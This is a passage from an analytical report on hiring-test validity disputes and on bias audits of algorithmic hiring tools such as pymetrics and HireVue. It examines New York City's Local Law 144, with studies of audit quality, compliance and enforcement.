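| Cognitive tests | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

For cognitive tests, dropping the range correction accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 decline. The rest comes from including jobs at every level of complexity, the newer GATB studies and two European reviews. The estimate for interviews recovered to 0.42 because a later review had found a higher observed correlation of 0.36.

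The revision could affect the third step of an adverse-impact case. In 1998, a rejected applicant who proposed structured interviews as a less discriminatory alternative to a cognitive test could have cited equal average validity for the two. Since 2022, the applicant can cite a higher average for interviews, but would still need evidence about the particular job and about the interviews' own impact.

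### The critics' replies

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, objected that the case against the old corrections was conceptual and lacked empirical evidence. They noted that cognitive tests show similar observed correlations in studies of applicants and of current workers, which suggests similar range restriction in both. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice not to correct concurrent studies. A related commentary described settings where range restriction would be large, such as when an employer is very selective or its earlier hiring method closely resembles the new test.

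Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered their critics in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023). They wrote that comparing applicants with current workers in the GATB data could not settle the matter, because neither group's employers had used the scores. They cited a 1984 review that did separate applicants by whether employers used the test. It found average correlations of 0.34 for current workers, 0.30 for applicants whose employers ignored the test and 0.26 for applicants whose employers used it. They agreed that analysts should correct for range restriction when they have the information to do so, but thought the critics' extreme settings were uncommon.

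They also repeated Hunter's method with the raw data from the newer GATB studies, reducing the pooled spread by 10% because earlier research had found that applicants for a particular job vary about that much less than the workforce as a whole. The estimated applicant spread was 6% wider than the hired workers' spread, compared with about 50% in Hunter's analysis. This is good evidence that his figure does not describe the newer studies, but weaker evidence about the older ones, which he had analyzed.

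Researchers could go back to the original reports for those. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, collected 467 GATB technical reports from a public database. They found 39 studies that compared different raters, while the Academy committee had counted four. The average reliability was 0.70, about midway between Hunter's assumption and the committee's. Their spread ratio was 0.77. With these two inputs, the worked example comes to 0.38.

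Even so, the two teams interpreted the 10% adjustment differently. Salgado and Moscoso thought the difference was small enough to support Hunter's method. Sackett and colleagues applied the adjustment to the ratio of 0.77 and got 0.86, which lowers the worked example to 0.34. Both teams used the same reports and earlier research, but nobody had recorded the scores of the people who applied for those jobs decades ago.

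### Disputes that more data might not end

Some of the disagreement is about what the test should predict. For jobs of medium complexity, Salgado and Moscoso estimated that cognitive ability has a corrected correlation of 0.55 with work-sample tests, 0.44 with supervisors' ratings and 0.37 with production records. Cucina and Hayes (2023) argued that supervisors' ratings may be a poor measure of performance and listed several paradoxes that follow from a lower estimate of the test's validity, including that cognitive ability would predict handgun shooting skill better than it predicts overall job performance. Sackett and colleagues agreed that ratings have problems and that other outcomes matter, but noted that most of what psychologists know about hiring tests comes from correlations with ratings. Better records of the ratings would not show whether supervisors value the right things.

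Newer studies have lowered the estimate again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett helped write, combined 153 samples from this century and found an observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that an early version of the analysis was biased, because many recent studies set out to show that some new test adds to what a cognitive test predicts. Sackett's team had the individual studies, so they could check this, and they found no difference in validity between studies with that aim and the others. Because the observed correlation is also low, the disputed range corrections can explain only part of the fall from 0.51.

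Nobody could run a similar check on integrity tests, which try to predict dishonesty and other misconduct at work. One review estimated their validity for job performance at 0.41, which Sackett and colleagues adjusted to 0.44. A later review estimated it at 0.18. Each review drew on about two dozen studies of applicants, totaling roughly 7,000 people, and the observed correlations differed even before statistical correction, at 0.25 and 0.11. Sackett and another psychologist tried to reconcile the two reviews in 2012 and failed. The earlier review included many unpublished studies from test publishers, and outsiders could not get the data.

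In 2023, Tippins asked for records that would prevent this problem with AI-based hiring tests. Speaking to the EEOC for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, she said the documentation should include the underlying data and enough detail for someone else to reproduce the calculations (*Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*). Sackett and colleagues had no such records for integrity tests. They averaged the two reviews' estimates and reported 0.31, which was well away from both.

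## 2018 to 2022: voluntary audits of hiring algorithms

The publishers of integrity tests kept their data private, but the tests they sold were fixed. By 2018 some vendors were selling software that built a new scoring rule for each employer. Upturn (2018), a research and advocacy group, described predictive tools that steered job advertisements, disqualified applicants and scored them on games. In 2020 two vendors invited outsiders to audit their products, and another group of researchers later tested two products without the vendors' help.

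### A scoring rule fitted to each employer

Pymetrics, a startup founded in 2013, had job applicants play twelve online games based on psychology experiments. Its software turned each person's play into 64 features. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a score from them in 2020:

1. A job analyst asked the employer what the job involved and how it measured performance.
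2. The employer had its high performers in that job, typically 50 to 100 people, play the games.
3. Pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of more than two million past players, to stand in for likely applicants.
4. An algorithm looked for a combination of features that separated the high performers from the comparison group.
5. A data scientist tested candidate models on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race. The search continued until a model met the four-fifths rule.
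6. The chosen model sorted applicants into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended". Pymetrics later rechecked the results and, by its own account, replaced models that failed.

A printed test such as the Wonderlic has one answer key, but pymetrics kept the same games and changed the key with each model. Joseph Tiffin used his sample at the Albemarle mill to defend existing tests, whereas a pymetrics client's sample determined the scoring itself, so any peculiarity of those 50 or 100 people could affect the scores. The algorithm also learned to tell the chosen employees from other past players, not from their weaker colleagues. It could do that partly by detecting a trait the employees shared, such as their age, that had nothing to do with how well they worked.

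Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, added that such tools often used incidental data, such as mouse clicks and response times, and could be trained on data with more variables than people. They complained that vendors rarely documented how they had cleaned the data or developed the algorithms.

One vendor's choices can also affect many employers. Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) found 42 models that more than one company used, so a person who failed a model at one company would also fail it at the others that used it. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. An employer following the Uniform Guidelines would not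 notice this, because it counts only its own applicants.

### The audit of pymetrics' code

In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for an audit, which four of the university's computer scientists carried out that summer. Pymetrics paid through a grant to the university and had to pay in full before it saw the findings. *Algorithm Audits*, by the lead auditor, Wilson, includes the contract, the budget and an agreement not to work for the company's competitors. The auditors could publish unfavorable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem, but they could not reveal its code, data or internal manuals.

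The auditors received internal documents and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template and seven came from completed projects. Only one of the seven included the data behind the model. Pymetrics chose five of the others at random and added one because the client had asked for extensive changes. The auditors worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided, and did not tell the company which tests they planned to run. They had agreed on five questions:

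- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying manipulated data?
- Could a careless or malicious employee of pymetrics release a biased model?
- Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the results?

Wilson and colleagues found that the code applied the rule correctly and did not use race or sex as an input. They tried to defeat the checks with manipulated employee data, for example by including too many white men. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model or produced one that passed. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

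The fifth question produced the most interesting results. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others, and groups differed in how they played, so the median could misrepresent them. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues compared seven ways of filling gaps in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by deleting known values and testing how well each method restored them. The median did worst. But when they filled the gaps in the reference group with the other methods, the existing model still met the four-fifths rule, even if only the top 20% of players passed.

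They also trained new models with each method. The published paper briefly states that no alternative outperformed the original in fairness or prediction, but the results in the report to the company are less clear-cut. One alternative had the best impact ratio when only the top 20% passed, but it identified 68% of the employer's high performers, compared with 75% for the original. Another was about as fair as the original and identified 77%. The differences are small, and the auditors warned that they might not hold for other data. Still, anyone proposing a less discriminatory alternative needs this kind of evidence, and the auditors could produce it only because they had the code and data to retrain the model.

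The agreed scope excluded whether the games measured anything useful and whether scores predicted job performance, questions the auditors considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. The auditors also agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. The scope also excluded the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

### Paid auditors and company co-authors

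Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli, who was listed last, a position computer scientists often reserve for a senior author. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) objected to the employees' authorship, the payment and the company's influence over the scope. They doubted that the pymetrics paper would have appeared if its results had contradicted the company's claims. They also pointed out that Wilson sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted it. They compared the arrangement to drug research, where company-funded studies can be individually rigorous but still collectively favor their sponsors.

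The auditors had addressed some of these points in the paper. If only unpaid audits counted as objective, they argued, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would work for nothing. They defended the narrow scope by saying that federal regulators had chosen the four-fifths rule and the groups to compare. A company that altered its models to meet some other standard might face a legal challenge. They also wrote that the pymetrics staff had contributed to the background, design and discussion but had not altered the audit's methods or results. The four academics wrote the earlier report alone, though they removed its section on model training at the company's request.

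The published contract and the separate report are good evidence that pymetrics did not dictate the audit's findings. They are weaker evidence against the complaint about scope, because a company can advertise an honest answer to a narrow question as an answer to a broader one. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli welcomed New York City's new law on bias audits and described the Northeastern audit as a way to ensure that her company's tests had no disparate impact. The auditors had checked how pymetrics tested models before release but had not checked how real applicants fared.

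### Results for real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained those results. Pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could remove confidential information from their paper but could not veto it. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

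Combining results across jobs can hide disparities that run in opposite directions. If one job's model passes 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants, and another does the reverse for equally large groups, the combined pass rates are equal. The researchers therefore examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where a model failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications.

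These results do not show that the Northeastern auditors misread the code. Their reference group contained equal numbers from each racial group and came from past players, who might differ from the people applying for a particular job. The auditors had raised this concern but could not fully test it. The yearly checks should have caught models that failed with real applicants, but the audit did not cover those checks. In the new data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers excluded positions where too few people had reported their race, so they expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact.

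Harver, another hiring-software company, acquired pymetrics in August 2022, so neither study describes the current product. In July 2025, the auditing firm BABL AI (2025) issued a letter of assurance on Harver's bias testing and noted that generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms did not yet exist.

### HireVue and the word "representative"

HireVue sold software that scored recorded video interviews and games. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's secret algorithms. In the complaint, *In re HireVue*, EPIC also accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition.

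In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of HireVue's software. Employers used ready-made assessments to rank students and other early-career applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and rejected the lowest-ranked. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the auditors read company documents and interviewed HireVue staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked each interviewee how the software could fail, then worked with HireVue to list remedies.

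The interviews and follow-up work revealed problems that a calculation of impact ratios would probably have missed. About 5% of videos contained too little for the software to score, so HireVue sent them to human reviewers. Minority candidates gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", more often, so more of their videos went to reviewers. HireVue then had the software score short answers too. That closed the gap in referrals, but ORCAA gave no figures on whether those candidates did better or worse as a result.

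ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It checked validity only by looking at whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. A model could match its reviewers' scores perfectly and still predict job performance poorly if the reviewers were poor judges. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which remedies the company had carried out.

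HireVue released the report in January 2021, and ORCAA's website directed readers to HireVue to download it. *Industry leadership*, HireVue's announcement of the results, described the audited product as "a representative pre-built assessment". ORCAA had written that the audit was not comprehensive and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, and it had not examined the custom assessments that predict outcomes such as sales. Readers who saw only the announcement could easily have thought that the audit covered more than it did, though HireVue could argue that it meant the product was representative only of its pre-built assessments.

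The same post announced that HireVue was dropping visual analysis, which had let facial movements affect scores. ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun before its audit, so the audit did not prompt the decision. When ORCAA examined the software, HireVue had already stopped building visual features into new models and was removing them from old ones at each model's annual review.

A second audit, by an industrial psychologist's firm, did consider validity evidence. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that both HireVue audits relied on documents, interviews and trials of the platform from a candidate's position, whereas the Northeastern team examined code.

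### Two personality predictors tested from outside

Humantic AI and Crystal sold software that inferred personality from a résumé or social media profile. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality*, tested both with only black-box access. They collected profiles from real job applicants, submitted different versions of each person's information, and compared the scores.

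Both products gave substantially different personality scores for the same person's résumé and LinkedIn profile, which the vendors treated as interchangeable. Crystal's scores also often changed when the researchers submitted the same résumé as plain text instead of a PDF. The second result is stronger evidence of a fault, because people may describe themselves differently on LinkedIn, but a résumé's file format has nothing to do with personality.

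Unstable scores limit how valid a test can be. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If scores from two versions of the same résumé correlated at 0.5, their correlation with job performance could not exceed about 0.71 (√0.5), and would probably be well below it. Rhea and colleagues cited a textbook standard of at least 0.90 reliability for tests used to make decisions about individuals, and concluded that neither product was a valid testing instrument.

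The auditors could not see why the scores changed, what data the vendors had trained on, or how employers used the results. Even stable scores would not have shown that the scores were valid, since software that gave everyone the same score would also pass the audit. The results apply to the versions the auditors tested, and either vendor could have fixed the file-format problem since.

### What each arrangement could establish

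| Study | Evidence the researchers had | What they could establish | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern audit of pymetrics | Code, internal documents and one client's data | Whether the standard process applied its own fairness test | Whether models treated real applicants evenly |
| ORCAA audit of HireVue | Company documents and interviews | How people thought the product could fail, and what HireVue planned to do | Whether HireVue had carried out its remedies |
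| Test of Humantic AI and Crystal | Inputs they chose and the scores that came back | Whether irrelevant changes altered scores | Why the scores changed |
| Later study of pymetrics applications | Scores and self-reported race across employers | Adverse impact at each position | Whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model |

Of the three early audits, the test of the personality predictors needed the least access and produced the most damaging result. It succeeded because the researchers were looking for a fault that showed up in the outputs. The Northeastern team needed access to the company's staff and internal procedures to make its findings about the checklist and the second reviewer.

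None of the four teams matched applicants' scores to their later performance at work. Pymetrics did study how people hired through its models performed, and it gave the Northeastern auditors a confidential presentation on the validity of its games. The auditors urged the company to publish those results.

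## 2021 to 2026: New York City's mandatory bias audits

Pymetrics and HireVue volunteered for their audits, but in late 2021 New York City made audits compulsory through Local Law 144, which forbids employers and employment agencies to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, revised them twice after public comment, and began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. No other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

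### Which tools the law covers

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It produces a simplified output about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation.
2. A computer at least partly worked out which inputs to use and how heavily to weight them.
3. The employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment about someone who has applied for a job or is up for promotion.

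The second condition excludes a points system whose weights a manager chose. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues point out in *Auditing Work* (2024) that this exempts even weights someone set by hand to discriminate. The third excludes software that searches for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

An output "substantially assists" an employer if the employer considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. If an employer ranks applicants by a résumé score worth 40% and two interviews worth 30% each, the law covers the scoring software. If the employer then lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises each interview's to 35%, the law no longer covers the same software. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor had wanted to stop employers from avoiding legal scrutiny in much the same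 way.

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The employer can choose its own auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved ones.

For a tool that picks people to move forward, the auditor calculates ordinary impact ratios from the selection rates. For a tool that scores people, the auditor finds the sample's median score and the share of each group that scored above it. Under the rule, this share is the group's scoring rate. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest scoring rate of any group to get its impact ratio.

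The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The Northeastern auditors of pymetrics had agreed not to test these combinations. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 ratios. The auditor also reports how many of the people the tool assessed had no recorded sex or race.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain the omission and still report the group's size and rate. One of the rule's sample tables, which covers about 2,600 applicants, shows why this exclusion is statistically reasonable. The only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But the exclusion mostly affects the same small groups year after year.

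The median is a more questionable choice. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, the actual selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) compared the city's measure with alternatives on theoretical examples and concluded that the city's measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells bias audits. They also thought an earlier draft of the rule, which compared average scores, was inadequate.

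### Real data, borrowed data and test data

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool. The records may come from several employers. An employer can rely on the pooled results if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, which the rule defines only as data that are not historical. In its official questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection declined to define statistical significance or to set any standard for test data. It forbade auditors to infer race or sex, which ruled out Kevin Murphy's method of guessing race from driver's license photographs, but it said that an employer that collects no demographic data could use test data. Such an employer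 can therefore commission an audit of made-up applicants in New York, whereas Section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines exposes an employer with no impact data to an inference of adverse impact.

The employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, along with the source of the data, the number of people of unknown race or sex, and the date it began using the tool. It must keep the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The City Council set the fine at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate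 violation.

### What the auditor need not see

An auditor can do all the required calculations from a spreadsheet with one row for each applicant, listing sex, race or ethnicity, and the score or decision. The rule does not require the auditor to see the tool's features, training data or model, or any evidence that scores predict job performance. The auditor does not even have to submit a test résumé, so the minimum is less than black-box access. Cen and Alur observe that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Some auditors choose to do more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats checks on a company's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for calculating the ratios rigorously.

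The department said its calculations were consistent with section 4 of the Uniform Guidelines, but it adopted nothing like section 15B's list of validation evidence. In its questions and answers, the department confirms that Local Law 144 requires no specific action after a bad result, such as a low impact ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

In another of the rule's sample tables, an imaginary employer scores applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, against 75% of Hispanic men, for an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could post that table, comply fully with Local Law 144 and keep using the tool without anyone having to check whether "culture fit" has anything to do with the job.

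A good audit result can be just as uninformative. Suppose a résumé scorer ignores the résumé and gives each applicant a random number. About half of every large group will score above the median, so the impact ratio will be close to 1 and the audit will look clean. With 500 men and 500 women, the ratio would exceed 0.90 in about nine audits out of ten. An auditor with black-box access could discover that the scores are random in minutes by submitting the same résumé twice.

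Small groups can also make a harmless tool look biased. If eight people receive random scores, there is about a 14% chance that two or fewer land above the median. The auditor then compares them with whichever group happened to score highest. The "culture fit" table divides 168 people into 14 combined groups, some with only four members, so a harmless tool could easily have produced some of the table's low ratios.

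Pooling records from several employers can hide opposite disparities, as pooling jobs could for pymetrics. Suppose that two employers use the same tool with different cutoffs for different jobs:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.875 |

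The rule allows both employers to post the pooled ratio of 0.875 if each supplied its own records, and the department has confirmed that they need not be hiring for the same type of job. Pooling helps small employers, which have too few records of their own to produce a meaningful ratio. An auditor with the pooled records could also calculate a separate ratio for each large employer, but the rule does not require this.

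### Employers that decide the law does not apply

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers had complied with the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

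The sample came mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The list the researchers sampled from also included employers already known to have posted audits, which may have raised the count. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or may have kept an unfavorable audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is violating the law. Of 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but to check,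 an investigator would need to know how much weight recruiters give the score, which an applicant cannot find out.

The dispute over this threshold began while the department was writing the rule. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments from January 2023 and found that vendors and hiring platforms thought the law too broad, while civil society groups repeatedly asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers would use it to exempt themselves. The department kept the test. The businesses' concern was reasonable, because without some threshold an employer might have to pay for an annual audit of software that barely affects its decisions. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any software that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That definition would cover some trivial tools, but an outsider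 could establish whether a tool is covered without studying how the employer uses it.

Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost $547,500, and a federal discrimination suit could cost more. A published ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring such a suit, and the law offers no protection to employers that publish one. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. They also report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

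### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group that has criticized the law.

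Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the unit of counting. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.80, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. If 2.3% of ratios are low, an audit with 23 independent ratios has about a 42% chance of containing at least one. This is only a rough check, because ratios in the same audit are not really independent, but it shows that low ratios can be rare and still appear in many audits. Every low ratio in the later study came from a comparison by race or by race and sex combined, none from sex alone.

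These figures come only from audits that employers were willing to publish, so they could understate the problem. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors told interviewers that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. The auditors see unpublished results, but this is their impression, and outsiders cannot check it.

About three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the rest used. In at least one audit, the "applicants'" scores came from a random-number function in Python. Such an audit is even less informative than an audit of the random résumé scorer, because the tool under audit did not produce the scores. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

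Missing records affected far more audits. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. The lowest possible selection rate for a group assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to it and that the tool rejected them all:

lowest rate = number selected ÷ (number who applied + number with missing data)

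The highest possible rate assumes that the tool selected all the missing people, so they are added to the numerator as well as the denominator. In the city's first sample table, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people have an unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

That assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same racial makeup as the others, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio could range from 0.77 to 0.94. So even in the department's invented example, the missing records could move a group across the 0.80 threshold. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These percentages are limits on what might be true and don't estimate how many tools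 have an adverse impact.

Some audits in the collection also appeared to pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that included identical figures, apparently from the same underlying analyses. A reader could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the city's formula requires. Most of those audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which chose the comparison group differently.

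Many reports also lacked basic facts about the tool. In 62% of audits the researchers could not identify the job, and in 86% they could not find when the employer had started using the tool, a date the law requires. They had trouble comparing 2023 and 2024 audits of the same product because the reports did not give version numbers.

Some vendors and auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not list the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave passing results even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result.

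### Auditors without a right to the data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023, and their accounts help explain some of these gaps. The law places its duties on employers because vendors are often outside the city's jurisdiction, but vendors often hold the data. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles and described having to be aggressive to get records. Others ran into nondisclosure agreements between vendors and their customers. Unlike the EEOC in *Kronos*, an auditor under Local Law 144 cannot subpoena records and can only request them, either directly or through the employer.

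Auditors who did get data had wide discretion over which records to use. One said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would produce excellent results. The department's guidance allows an employer to limit the data to a region or period and says only that the audit should explain why. Other interviewees described auditors who guessed race and sex from names, despite the ban. They also described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male, a method that could not show how the client's tool treated women.

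The people interviewed also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some combined the audit with advice on fixing the tool, and others thought advising a client disqualified them from auditing that client's tool. One argued that working closely with clients on their records made a better audit possible. Some employers had another of their own departments do early audits, which the final rule forbids.

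The same kinds of difficulty appear even when software does the arithmetic. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built a tool for Eticas, an auditing company, to automate the calculations New York City requires. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* lists data requirements, the range of groups included and the reliability of the data among the problems that lawmakers elsewhere should address before copying New York. A company can automate the ratios fairly easily, but the software cannot fill in an applicant's race if nobody asked for it.

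### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

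The gap is large, but the two counts cover only part of the problem. The 17 are possible violations, not companies found to have broken the law. They concern the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits, so we can't tell from the reviews how many employers should have posted an audit and did not.

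The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither in these reviews. It relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because the department would have received little evidence either way. To complain, an applicant would have to know that a tool had scored them and that the score counted for more than any other factor, and then reach an agency that most test callers could not reach.

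The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews, system documents and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. A demonstration would give the city something close to black-box access, which the law does not guarantee to auditors. But the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

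Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city could ask employers that use a well-known scoring product how much weight they give its scores, without waiting for a new law. Such inquiries would catch employers that wrongly exempt themselves, but they would not improve the audits of employers that comply, since an employer can follow the rule exactly and still post a pooled ratio for a tool that has never been validated.

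### The case for the law as a first step

Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed approved of the law's aims but doubted that it worked well. One compared it to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes better ones possible.

The law did produce evidence that voluntary audits had not. Before 2023, outsiders who wanted to know how hiring software treated different groups had to depend on a few vendors that chose to cooperate. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had assembled 116 audits and released the combined data. More than half of the audits had at least one unfavorable ratio. The researchers could also calculate the effect of missing records because the department had required auditors to count those records.

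The audits could also help someone who sues, because they measure the tool separately from the final hires. The workers in *Wards Cove* had no such records of each step. A pooled audit would help much less than one based on the employer's own applicants.

Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making vendors' customers measure their hiring tools and discuss whether they need them. They have a little evidence for this from an employer that told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that audits had led clients to gather the facts about an AI system into a single document. The auditor sells audits and so has a reason to praise them, but a company that has never written down what its software does would have trouble answering any deeper inquiry.

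The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) may lead to better information, since it orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. For job applicants, an important comparison between software and human screening is still missing. The employer that dropped its software presumably went back to having people screen applications, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to publish impact ratios for human screening.

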